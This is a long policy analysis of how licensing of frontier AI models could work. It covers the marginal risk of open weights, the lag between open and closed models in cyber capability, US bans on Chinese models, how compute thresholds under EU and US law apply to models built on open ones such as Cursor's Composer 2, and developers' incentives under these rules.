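Some developers already take extra care before publishing weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing and strengthening, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during the delay, then published the weights under the permissive MIT license. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary precaution with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations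 to register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Two weeks is long enough to find some problems, but access is unrestricted once the weights are published.

### How much risk a release adds

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that regulators should consider the marginal risk of open models, meaning the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found too little evidence to estimate this risk for most kinds of harm.

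Evidence since then shows open models becoming more capable of harm, but it rarely includes the comparison Kapoor and colleagues wanted. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This harm would be evidence of marginal risk only if the attacker could not have done as well with a closed model or older hacking tools, and the use of a DeepSeek model doesn't show that.

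Nobel and colleagues mention WormGPT, a tool built on the open model GPT-J, which criminals used to write malware and convincing phishing emails. This older case has the same weakness, since other models can write convincing emails too. A comparison by CAISI (2026) is more informative about new abilities. CAISI found that the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released openly in June, were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Before June, someone who wanted that level of ability generally had to get it from a company that could suspend their account.

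Marginal risk also depends on which open models already exist. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026. By then, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available to download for almost four weeks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka scores Ergo at 323 and Kimi at 337 on an index of general capability. If an American agency had refused Ergo a license, anyone looking for a capable open model could have used Kimi instead. The index doesn't measure biology or hacking separately, so an agency would still have to check whether Ergo was unusually strong in either.

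A regulator that always compared a new model with the best existing open one might never refuse anything, because each release would add only a little to the one before it, even if ten releases together added a lot. The regulator could instead compare each model with the open models available on a fixed date, or set an absolute limit for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. An absolute limit makes sense only until an open model passes it, because refusing later models would then mainly punish their developers.

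### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The lag between closed and open models determines how long defenders have to prepare for an ability before anyone can download a model that has it. It also determines how much a refusal can achieve. Testers have measured the lag in several ways during 2026.

Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged 8 points on its index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By September 1, Mozilla put the gap on the same index at 5 points, though it shrinks whenever an important open model comes out and grows again with the next closed one.

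Cybersecurity matters more to most licensing proposals than average ability. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested models on 70 narrow cyber tasks and found GLM-5.2 comparable to the most cyber-capable models released four months before it. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, reports a later, less alarming result, in which even the stronger GLM-5.3 matched only the best closed models of 6 or 7 months earlier.

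| Published in 2026 | Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | General capability | Average since January | 4 months |
| July | CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July | CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| July | AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| October | Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
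| December | Raschka | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| December | Raschka | General capability | Amazon Ergo (best US model) | 177 days |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4, when Moonshot published its weights, and 93 days behind on December 3. Raschka counted up to the later date, which made the lag longer although the model was no worse. The choice of tests matters too. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that an American developer found Z.ai's newest open model comparable to one that developers had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier, when both were tested on building complete cyber exploits. The committee concludes that a safe lag of six months no longer exists in cybersecurity. Barry's result gives reason to doubt that this holds for cyber abilities in general, though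 a developer's test of one dangerous skill can be correct even if the average lag is longer.

All these figures compare models that outsiders can use. Closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, so the true lag in research may be longer. The lag between public models is more useful to a licensing agency because it shows how long an ability has been publicly available before open release makes it impossible to withdraw.

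A lag of about four months could justify a compromise between the three designs. An agency could let a developer first offer a model through its own servers, study how people misuse it, and decide some months later whether to allow release of the weights. Open developers would lose time but might still be allowed to release their models. This rule would suit a company like OpenAI, which already sells access to models, but it would be harder on a university, which may have no servers for offering its model to the public.

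### Open models from abroad

Each of these designs assumes the agency has some power over the developer. The strongest downloadable models now come from China, and a Chinese company doesn't need an American license to post weights online. The United States could demand one, but once the weights are public, an American can copy them from any other user.

The White House has a voluntary framework under which companies submit closed models for government review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, and officials have so far treated Chinese models as a separate question of access and procurement.

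Procurement is easier to control than downloading. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on October 1, 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the bill, which would bar the federal government from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern". Agencies would have to remove such models from their existing systems, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules.

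The bill would apply based on a developer's nationality and connections, regardless of training compute or release terms, and the government would not need to show that a particular model was dangerous. The bill would not require a license or reporting. A Chinese developer could still publish anything, and private companies in the United States could still use it.

The bill covers open-source reliance because it would also stop agencies from buying software built on a banned model. An American company that fine-tuned a Chinese model to process insurance claims could keep its private customers but would lose its federal ones. Zhou expects that companies serving federal agencies might use fewer Chinese models in general, since they may not want to maintain two versions of a product. The Senate's proposed defense budget law for 2027 contains a similar ban for the Department of Defense. That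 ban names ten Chinese developers and extends to models derived from theirs.

One such ban is already in force. In October, the Department of Homeland Security barred civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products or third-party products developed with its models, according to Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, a report in the state-owned Global Times. An analyst Zhang quotes thinks the order will raise agencies' costs without containing the models, because anyone can run them independently. The analyst seems right that the order won't contain the models. Zhang also cites CNBC's finding that, every week since February 8, Chinese models have handled more than 30 percent of the tokens that American companies send through OpenRouter, with a peak of 46 percent.

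A total import ban would go further. Senator Hawley proposed one in 2025, and his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* describes the bill as prohibiting the import of AI technology from China. A ban could stop large, law-abiding companies from using Chinese models, because they have lawyers and customers to answer to. It would do much less to stop a criminal with a copy on a private server, and nothing to stop one in another country. Requiring a license to operate such models commercially could have a similar effect. That would give the agency power over cloud companies that host the models, but it too would leave out the people most likely to misuse them.

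A procurement ban can still be sensible if the worry is that a foreign model might leak government data or contain hidden flaws, because the ban keeps the model out of government systems. It does little to stop strangers from using the model to attack American networks.

Licensing domestic models also has a bigger downside when foreign models don't face the same delay. Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out, and a three-month license review would have increased that to about 265 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been unaffected, so American companies looking for an open model would have had a stronger reason to choose a Chinese one. Delaying closed American models by three months could narrow their public lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro from 93 days to almost nothing.

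That estimate assumes that Chinese developers would have progressed at the same speed. The House Homeland Security Committee says that major Chinese developers trained their models partly on outputs they had extracted from American ones through fraudulent accounts. To the extent that they did, delaying the release of American models would slow Chinese ones as well. The situation could also change if the Chinese government restricted foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The committee mentions reports that the government has considered this.

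## Who needs a license for a model built on an open one

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to VentureBeat, an outside developer found Kimi's name in Cursor's network traffic within hours. Cursor then confirmed that it had used Kimi. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company continued Kimi's pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorized commercial partnership through Fireworks, a company that hosts models.

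An American licensing agency could require Cursor to apply for a license but would have little power over Moonshot. The agency would have to decide whether building on an open model made a license unnecessary, easier to get or harder to get. No law settles this for licenses yet. But legislators and regulators have divided reporting and safety duties between original and later developers, and a licensing law would need similar rules.

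### Whether reliance should lower or raise the burden

One reason to lower the burden is that an agency shouldn't have to examine the same model repeatedly. Suppose a full review takes three months of staff time, a review of later changes takes two weeks, and 20 companies build on one open model. Reviewing all 20 products in full would take 60 months. Reviewing the open model once and then each company's changes would take about 12.

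This works only if the findings about the base model still hold after further training. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mainly makes a model better at choosing solutions it could already find occasionally. If they are right, an agency that gave the base model many attempts at each dangerous task would discover most of the abilities a later developer could bring out. During training, Cursor's model improved both in its average success rate on coding tasks and in how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model had become able to solve a wider range of tasks.

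That result comes from one company and concerns only programming, but further training clearly made a difference. Composer 2 scored 73.7 percent on a public test of software engineering in several programming languages. Composer 2.5, which Cursor built from the same Kimi weights, scored 79.8 percent, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Examining Kimi K2.5 reveals less about Cursor's product as Cursor does more training.

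One reason to raise the burden on companies that build on open models is that there may be nobody accountable for the base model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Nearly all had a descriptive page, but a quarter of the 500 had no fields for safety information. Developers also rarely explained in any standard way which other models had shaped theirs through distillation or synthetic data. Within the 500, the more popular models were no better documented than the rest. A company that builds on a poorly documented model may inherit a flaw without knowing it.

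However, a later developer that has the weights can test the base model more thoroughly than a company building on a closed model can. There is little reason to demand more from a company just because its base was open. Whether a competent examiner has studied the base matters more. If an agency had already licensed the base, a later developer could apply with evidence about only its own changes. If nobody had examined it, the developer would have to provide evidence about the whole model. The law would still need to set how large a change must be to require an application.

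### The European one-third rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an indication of such a change, so the company becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

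The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Suppose a company fine-tunes two models on 1 trillion tokens each, one with 10 billion parameters and one with 100 billion. By the usual formula, this takes 6 × 10^22 operations for the smaller model and 6 × 10^23 for the larger. If the original developers trained each model on 10 trillion tokens, each modification used a tenth of the original compute, so the rule treats both alike.

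Cursor's experiments offer some support for measuring a modification by its compute. The company continued pre-training a smaller open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, with three different amounts of compute, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. Versions with lower prediction error before the reinforcement learning scored higher after it. But the experiments covered only three versions of one model, and they measured general coding ability rather than danger.

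A relative threshold is very permissive for the largest models. A company could add 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American reporting threshold, to a model that took 10^27 without becoming a provider in the EU. The one-third rule can also miss a small amount of fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards or trains it in a dangerous specialty. The figure is only indicative, so the European Commission could still argue that such a change had significantly altered the risk. But it expects later developers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and it acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to meet the threshold.

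A company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. Its duties are much heavier if the original model posed systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for such models. The Commission reasons that the original developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen how so much further training would change the risk.

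Many developers keep their training compute secret. If the later developer doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That third is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't.

The rule is also unclear about chains of modifications. Suppose five companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30 percent to the total compute used so far. The last model will have taken about 3.7 times as much compute as the first. If "the original model" means the one each company received, none of them has become a provider. If it means the first model in the chain, the second company has exceeded the limit, because its addition equals 39 percent of the first model's compute.

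### The American rules on later training

California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), used a fixed threshold instead of a fraction. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with their own safety duties but no need for a license. Below the threshold, the result would have been a derivative, and the original developer would have remained responsible.

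The original developer therefore had to describe in its safety protocol how it tested for the risks of later modifications, including the risk that someone would use its model to create another dangerous one. The requirement to be able to shut down the model covered only the copies the developer controlled, and the developer didn't have to file a second compliance statement when it first released a derivative.

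The definition of a derivative covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which looks like a drafting mistake. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, unless someone had combined it with other software. *Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, assigns cheap fine-tuning to the original developer, which is probably what legislators meant.

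California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act both add the compute for the original training run to the compute for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Neither has a separate threshold for modifications. This rule is clear enough when one company does all the training, but much less so when a second company takes over.

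### One model, two developers

Suppose developer A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. Developer B trains it further with 2 × 10^25 and sells access to the result. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, 18 percent of them B's. If A had done all the training, it would have passed 10^26.

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Notification and safety duties | No provider duties if B knows or can estimate A's compute; otherwise notification and safety duties |
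| SB 1047 (vetoed) | None | None |
| SB 53 | None | Unclear; reporting duties if A's compute counts |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | None | Probably at least reporting duties |
| A license at 10^26, worded like SB 53 | No license needed | Unclear |

In the EU, A has the duties that come with systemic risk because it has passed 10^25. B used 2 × 10^25, less than a third of A's compute, so B isn't a provider. But if A has kept its total secret and B can't estimate it, the limit for B falls to 3.3 × 10^24. B used about six times that much, so it would be a provider.

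B may be able to avoid this by estimating A's training compute. B has the weights, so it knows the model's size. If the model has 500 billion active parameters, B needs evidence that A trained it on at least 20 trillion tokens, because 6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion is 6 × 10^25, three times B's own compute.

Under SB 1047, neither developer would have had any duties. A's model fell short of 10^26 operations, and the fine-tuning threshold applied only to developers who fine-tuned a covered model. Counting the two runs together would not have changed this, because 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have cost about $77 million at the prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, and a covered model had to cost more than $100 million.

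SB 53 can support either answer. Its clause on later modifications doesn't require the same developer to have trained the preceding model, which suggests that A's compute counts and that B's product is a frontier model. But the act imposes its duties on frontier developers, and it defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. If this definition counts only the 2 × 10^25 operations B itself used, B isn't a frontier developer, and nobody has to report on its product even though it is a frontier model.

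Counting A's compute would also mean that anyone who fine-tunes an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations has arguably trained a frontier model. A student who fine-tuned such a model for a day on one A100 chip would add about 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold, and would have to publish a report before sharing the result. A court could avoid this by pointing to the phrase "other material modifications", which implies that fine-tuning must also be material to count, but the act doesn't define "material".

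The FRONTIER Act is more likely than SB 53 to cover B. The U.S. House text defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model using enough compute to meet the threshold, and it lacks SB 53's wording about the compute the developer itself has used.

The federal bill has a different problem. It counts any "other substantial modification", but defines that as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as publishing its weights or adding a feature. Such a change may take no training compute, and A's model wasn't a frontier model when B started. This hardly matters if B fine-tuned the model, because the bill lists fine-tuning separately. But if B continued the pre-training, as Cursor did with Kimi, B could argue that it had neither fine-tuned the model nor changed its deployment. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could clarify this in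 the criteria for substantial modifications, which would be due within 180 days of enactment.

The uncertainty would be a bigger problem under a licensing law. B can publish a report even if it is unsure whether the law requires one, but if it is unsure whether it needs a license, it must either apply and wait or release the model and risk a violation.

A legislature could solve most of this by requiring a license only if the total exceeds 10^26 operations and the applicant contributed some minimum share of them. With a minimum of 10^25 operations, which cost about $7 million in 2024, B would need a license and the student wouldn't. The law would have to treat affiliated companies as one developer, or B could avoid the license by dividing its training among subsidiaries.

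### Composer 2 under the same rules

Unlike B, Cursor did most of the training itself. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a statement by Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, that Kimi accounted for roughly a quarter of all the compute that went into Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) has him describing a quarter of the pre-training, which isn't quite the same. Taking eWeek's version together with Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5 gives

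Composer 2's total ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Cursor's share ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the limit under the one-third rule. This makes it Composer 2's provider if it offers the model in the EU. The Commission's cumulative count also includes the compute used to train any existing weights a developer starts from, so Composer 2 would exceed 10^25 FLOP and the Commission would presume systemic risk, even though Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold. Robinson's figure is rough, but the total exceeds 10^25 as long as Kimi K2.5 accounts for less than 58 percent of it.

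Cursor's model seems to be general-purpose, because it began as a general model and can answer questions and write plans as well as program. Cursor might disagree on the grounds that the model specializes in programming.

No American compute threshold would have applied to Composer 2. Even with Kimi's training included, it took less than a quarter of 10^26 operations. Composer 2.5 was also below 10^26. According to The Decoder, Cursor says that 85 percent of that model's compute budget went to Cursor's own further training. That share implies a total of about 3.9 × 10^25 operations.

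Cursor's next model may exceed 10^26 operations without being built on an open model. Cursor and SpaceXAI are training a larger model from scratch with ten times as much compute, which would be about 4 × 10^26 operations if the comparison is with Composer 2.5. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. Cursor has also told two congressional committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. SpaceX's revenue would now count toward the revenue tests in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, since both include affiliates.

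### When the original developer is out of reach

Moonshot is at least a known company that does business with Cursor's supplier. Other developers publish weights under a pseudonym or go bankrupt after publishing them. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model on a public website is the uploader, rather than the website, so officials may have nobody to contact if the upload is anonymous.

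A later developer could meet some likely license conditions without the original developer's help, but not others.

| Condition | What B can do without A |
|---|---|
| Test the finished model for dangerous abilities | All of it |
| Report the total training compute | Measure its own and estimate A's |
| Describe the training data | Describe only the data it added |
| Report safety incidents during training | Report only its own |
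| Protect the weights from theft | Protect only its own version |
| Monitor users and suspend accounts | Do so on its own service |
| Withdraw the model | Withdraw its own version, if it hasn't published the weights |

If an agency required complete answers to everything in the table, nobody could get a license for a product built on an abandoned model. If it asked only for what B can provide, it might miss a flaw that A had trained into the model, since testers may never try the input that triggers it. An agency might accept that risk for a coding assistant but not for software that controls a power station.

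The EU requires a later developer to document only its modification, so the developer can mostly provide what is required. But if an original developer outside the EU has clearly prohibited distribution and use of its model there, a company that still builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider, even if it has changed nothing. That company might have to summarize training data it has never seen.

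Keeping the original developer responsible, as SB 1047 would have done for most derivatives, also has limits. Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor or correct what others do with them. Only 21.2 percent of the models they studied came with an acceptable use policy. Such policies are also hard to enforce, because permissive release terms such as Apache 2.0 leave little room for restrictions on use, and copyright may not cover model weights. A legislature can reasonably expect A to test for foreseeable modifications before it publishes the weights, but not to supervise B.

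An agency could supply some of the missing information by examining popular open models itself. America's CAISI already evaluates Chinese open models such as GLM-5.2. Published results would give all later developers the same evidence about a base model's abilities, and small companies would benefit most because they can't afford extensive tests. But the agency still couldn't reconstruct how the original developer chose its data or handled problems during training.

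### Reliance on open code and data

If a rule defined reliance to include open code and data as well as weights, almost every developer would meet the definition. Besides Kimi's weights, Cursor used a published reinforcement learning method, ran experiments on an open Qwen model and measured its progress with public tests. Even a closed laboratory that trains its models from scratch probably uses open-source programming tools and public collections of web pages.

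*What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) explains that the Act normally requires suppliers of components for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure, to give the system's maker written documentation. Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models.

That line makes sense for licensing too, because weights can carry knowledge of pathogens or hacking, which a general programming tool doesn't give a model. Some datasets can also provide dangerous knowledge, but a legislature worried about data on pathogen experiments could regulate that data directly, whether or not it was open.

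Reliance on another model's outputs is harder to define. A developer may deliberately train on text from an open model, but it may also do so unknowingly, because web pages now contain a lot of text that models wrote.

Even a rule limited to open weights by itself would cover far too many developers, since most of those in Mozilla's survey used open models. It would require a license from a clinic that fine-tuned a small open model to sort appointment requests, but not from a laboratory that trained the world's most capable model from scratch.

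A yes-or-no test also doesn't account for how much the later developer has added. Kimi's share of the compute fell from about 25 percent in Composer 2 to 15 percent in Composer 2.5, and it would keep falling if Cursor trained the same weights further. Cursor would still count as relying on Kimi under the test even if that share fell to 1 percent.

Asking about reliance on an open model is more useful when a developer already needs a license for another reason. The developer could state which published weights it started from, whether an agency has examined them, and how much compute it added. An agency could then reuse its findings if it had licensed the base model, or examine the whole model if nobody had reviewed the base.

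## How the two triggers change developers' incentives

A license tied to a compute threshold gives developers a reason to train smaller models, and an exemption for open models gives them a reason to publish their models. How strongly they react depends on how much burden they avoid, so licensing should change their behavior more than the reporting duties in most current laws do.

### Stopping just below a threshold

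Crossing a compute threshold sharply raises a developer's costs but barely changes the model. If doubling compute cuts prediction error above the floor by about 3 percent, as in the earlier example, a developer that shrinks a planned run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25 avoids the license and raises that error by only about half a percent. A developer that had planned 10^27 operations would have to cut its run by nine-tenths to avoid the license, which would raise the error by about 12 percent.

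Suppose a license costs a developer $20 million in staff time, testing and lost sales, and each 10 percent of extra compute above the threshold of 10^26 operations adds $5 million to its profit. Four such increases cover the cost of the license, so a developer planning to use between 10^26 and about 1.46 × 10^26 operations would do better to stop just below the threshold. If crossing the threshold only requires a report that costs $500,000 to prepare, the range ends at about 1.01 × 10^26. Both ranges could be wider in practice. Developers tend to stop training when more compute no longer pays for itself, so the last part of a run adds little profit.

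A developer can also try to lower its training compute count without giving up capability. Ansari cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using more inference compute than would otherwise make sense. The EU's cumulative count includes the compute used to produce any existing weights a developer starts from, so it would cover much of the first three. It doesn't cover inference for customers, but heavy inference makes every answer more expensive, so it suits a developer with a few demanding customers better than one with millions of users.

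Training with less compute makes an advanced developer's models less capable, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says some companies might still find "creative ways" to count compute, or move their training to countries with looser rules. It mentions proposals to monitor training runs below the threshold, which could reveal companies that split up their training or outsource part of it.

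Avoiding the license also puts a developer further behind as frontier training runs grow. If training compute doubles every six months, the rate in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a developer that stayed just below 10^26 for two years would end up with a sixteenth of the compute of a rival that started at the same level and kept pace with the frontier. A company that wants to lead would probably accept the license eventually. Those that stay below the threshold are more likely to compete on price or in narrow markets.

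No one seems to have documented a developer limiting a training run to stay below a compute threshold. Developers have had little reason to, since no compute-based license exists. The Hoover Institution notes that the US executive order of June 2026 on federal testing explicitly rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing. Outsiders would also struggle to detect avoidance. A cluster of models just below 10^26 would suggest it, but Epoch AI's compute estimates from test scores are too rough to reveal one. A fall in compute doesn't prove avoidance either, as GPT-5 shows.

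A legislature could reduce the incentive to avoid licensing by phasing in the duties, for example by requiring notification at 10^25 operations, testing at 5 × 10^25 and a license at 10^26. The license would then add less to the developer's existing duties, but a developer that reached 10^26 would still face the full wait for a licensing decision.

### What a license costs a newcomer

Part of the cost of a license is the same for every applicant. If an application costs $5 million to prepare, it adds about 7 percent to the $70 million that 10^26 operations cost in 2024, but only 0.5 percent to a training budget of $1 billion.

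Delay probably matters more. An established company can keep selling its previous model while the agency examines the next one, but a start-up with one model and no sales has to keep paying its staff and renting chips. If that costs $10 million a month, the start-up needs $30 million to get through a three-month review, and it has to raise the money before investors know whether it will get the license.

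Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that heavy licensing requirements could be prohibitively expensive for smaller developers. Their figures come from medicine. One study they cite, of 63 products approved between 2009 and 2018, put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. That figure covers research and development, so it is weak evidence of how much the approval itself costs. Another study found that new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from incumbents.

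The US Food and Drug Administration's review times are more directly relevant. The median was 2.8 years for drug applications between 1986 and 1992, and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. Researchers found that the agency may have shortened reviews partly by relying on weaker evidence. Ten months would still be a long wait in AI, where a developer could lose its lead after a delay of only three months.

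The same agency also licenses AI in medical devices. It approved the first such device in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024, with annual approvals rising from 64 in 2018 to 221 in 2023, so licensing didn't stop that market from growing. But those devices have defined medical uses, which makes them easier to test. Guha and colleagues compare premarket tests to car crash tests, which imitate common real accidents, and point out that the developer of a foundation model may not know how people will use it. If the standards are vague, a company that has applied before will have a better idea than a newcomer of how much evidence is enough.

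If an agency requires a new license for small changes, developers have a reason to save up improvements, including safety fixes, and submit them together. The Food and Drug Administration has begun to explore plans that let one approval cover certain later changes. An AI agency could do the same, but it would have to decide in advance which changes are safe.

All of this evidence comes from analogous cases. No developer has yet applied for a license triggered by compute, so any estimate of what one would cost is a forecast.

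### Whether incumbents would gain

Critics of licensing argue that it would protect the companies that already lead. Fewer rivals could afford to enter, and the leaders could use their expertise and lobbying to shape the license conditions. Guha and colleagues cite research that links lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health care occupations. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds in a policy brief on their article that setting up an agency and its criteria would take months or years. If the license requirement took effect before the agency was ready, companies with models already on the market could keep selling them while newcomers waited.

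A high compute threshold can spare small firms from licensing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate of $70 million to $290 million for developing Google's Gemini Ultra, and Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million. Universities and small companies don't train models on that scale. They might even gain customers while larger rivals waited for licenses. As chips get cheaper, small firms will lose this protection unless the law also sets a minimum training cost, as California's SB 1047 did.

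This reply is more convincing about universities and small businesses than about competition among the leading companies. A well-funded start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI or Anthropic is the newcomer most likely to force them to cut prices, but it will exceed any threshold they exceed.

Exempting newcomers altogether would solve that problem, but it would also exempt those with risky models. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage criticizes the EU AI Act for treating small businesses and open source as "basically untouchable". He agrees that bigger companies generally have riskier models, but thinks the link is too loose to write into law as a fixed rule. Guha and colleagues make a similar objection to a 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, which would have required licenses only from platforms with many users and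 high sales. Such a rule might not have covered OpenAI before it released ChatGPT, when it was still relatively obscure.

Better products may also justify some loss of competition. Several studies found that service quality in health care occupations improved after states began to license them, though other research suggests that stricter requirements bring smaller and smaller gains. Guha and colleagues also suggest starting with "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. In financial technology, such trials improved communication between companies and regulators and encouraged innovation. Sandboxes could also give newcomers some of the experience that incumbents already have.

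The leading companies' views are mixed evidence on whether licensing favors incumbents. Altman once proposed licenses but now opposes them, which is odd if licensing mainly benefits companies like his. However, a company can dislike a license and still suffer less from it than its rivals do. Licensing would probably give incumbents an advantage, but the size of that advantage depends heavily on how long reviews take.

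### The choice to open a model

An exemption for open models gives a developer another way to avoid a license or other duties. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) use game theory to study when a developer would take such an exemption. They model rules such as the EU's exemption of open models from some documentation duties.

The game has two players. A "generalist" develops a foundation model, and a "specialist" adapts it to a particular use. The regulator first announces how open a model must be to qualify for the exemption and how much it will cost a developer if its model doesn't qualify. The two companies then negotiate how to share revenue. Finally, the generalist decides how open to make its model, and then the specialist decides how much to improve it.

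| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ω | Openness of the generalist's model, from almost 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open) | The generalist chooses |
| θ | Openness the regulator requires for the exemption | 0.5 |
| p | Penalty, or regulatory cost, for a model less open than θ | To be calculated |
| α0 | Performance of the original model | 1 |
| α1 | Performance after the specialist's work | 1 |
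| δ | Generalist's negotiated share of revenue, which shrinks as it opens the model | 0.5 |
| ε | Reputational benefit of full openness, per unit of performance | 0.1 |
| c | Cost of running the model, per unit of performance | 0.01 |

Revenue equals the final performance, α1. The generalist's payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α1 − α0ω − cα1(1 − ω) − p

and the penalty disappears if ω is at least θ. Openness thus replaces income from sales with a better reputation. It also means more work to document and release the model safely, which costs α0ω, but it saves on hosting because users run the model themselves. The specialist pays (α1 − α0)²/ω to improve the model, so a given improvement costs half as much if the model is twice as open.

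A generalist that opens its model just enough to qualify, instead of keeping it closed, loses δθα1 in revenue and spends α0θ on the release. It gains εθα1 in reputation and saves cθα1 in running costs. The two choices are equally good when the penalty equals the net loss:

p = θ(δ + α0/α1 − ε − c)α1

With the values in the table, this gives

p = 0.5 × (0.5 + 1 − 0.1 − 0.01) × 1 = 0.695

The developer therefore opens its model only if the penalty exceeds about 0.70. For simplicity, the example fixes α1 at 1. In the full game, the specialist would raise the performance of a half-open model to about 1.19, and this threshold would fall to about 0.64.

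Even a high penalty may not produce an open model, because the developer may withdraw from the market instead. In the example with α1 fixed, the generalist earns 0.49 from a closed model before any penalty, but loses 0.205 if it opens the model halfway. If it can withdraw and earn nothing, it will do so once the penalty exceeds 0.49. With a less demanding definition of openness (θ at 0.25), the generalist earns 0.14 from opening its model, so it would rather open than withdraw, and the penalty needed to make it open falls to about 0.35.

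### Who gains from an openness rule

Both companies can gain when the original model is weak. Qiu and colleagues give an example in which α0 is 0.1, c is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, and the companies renegotiate their shares when the rule changes.

| | No rule | θ = 0.6 and p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Almost 0 | 0.6 |
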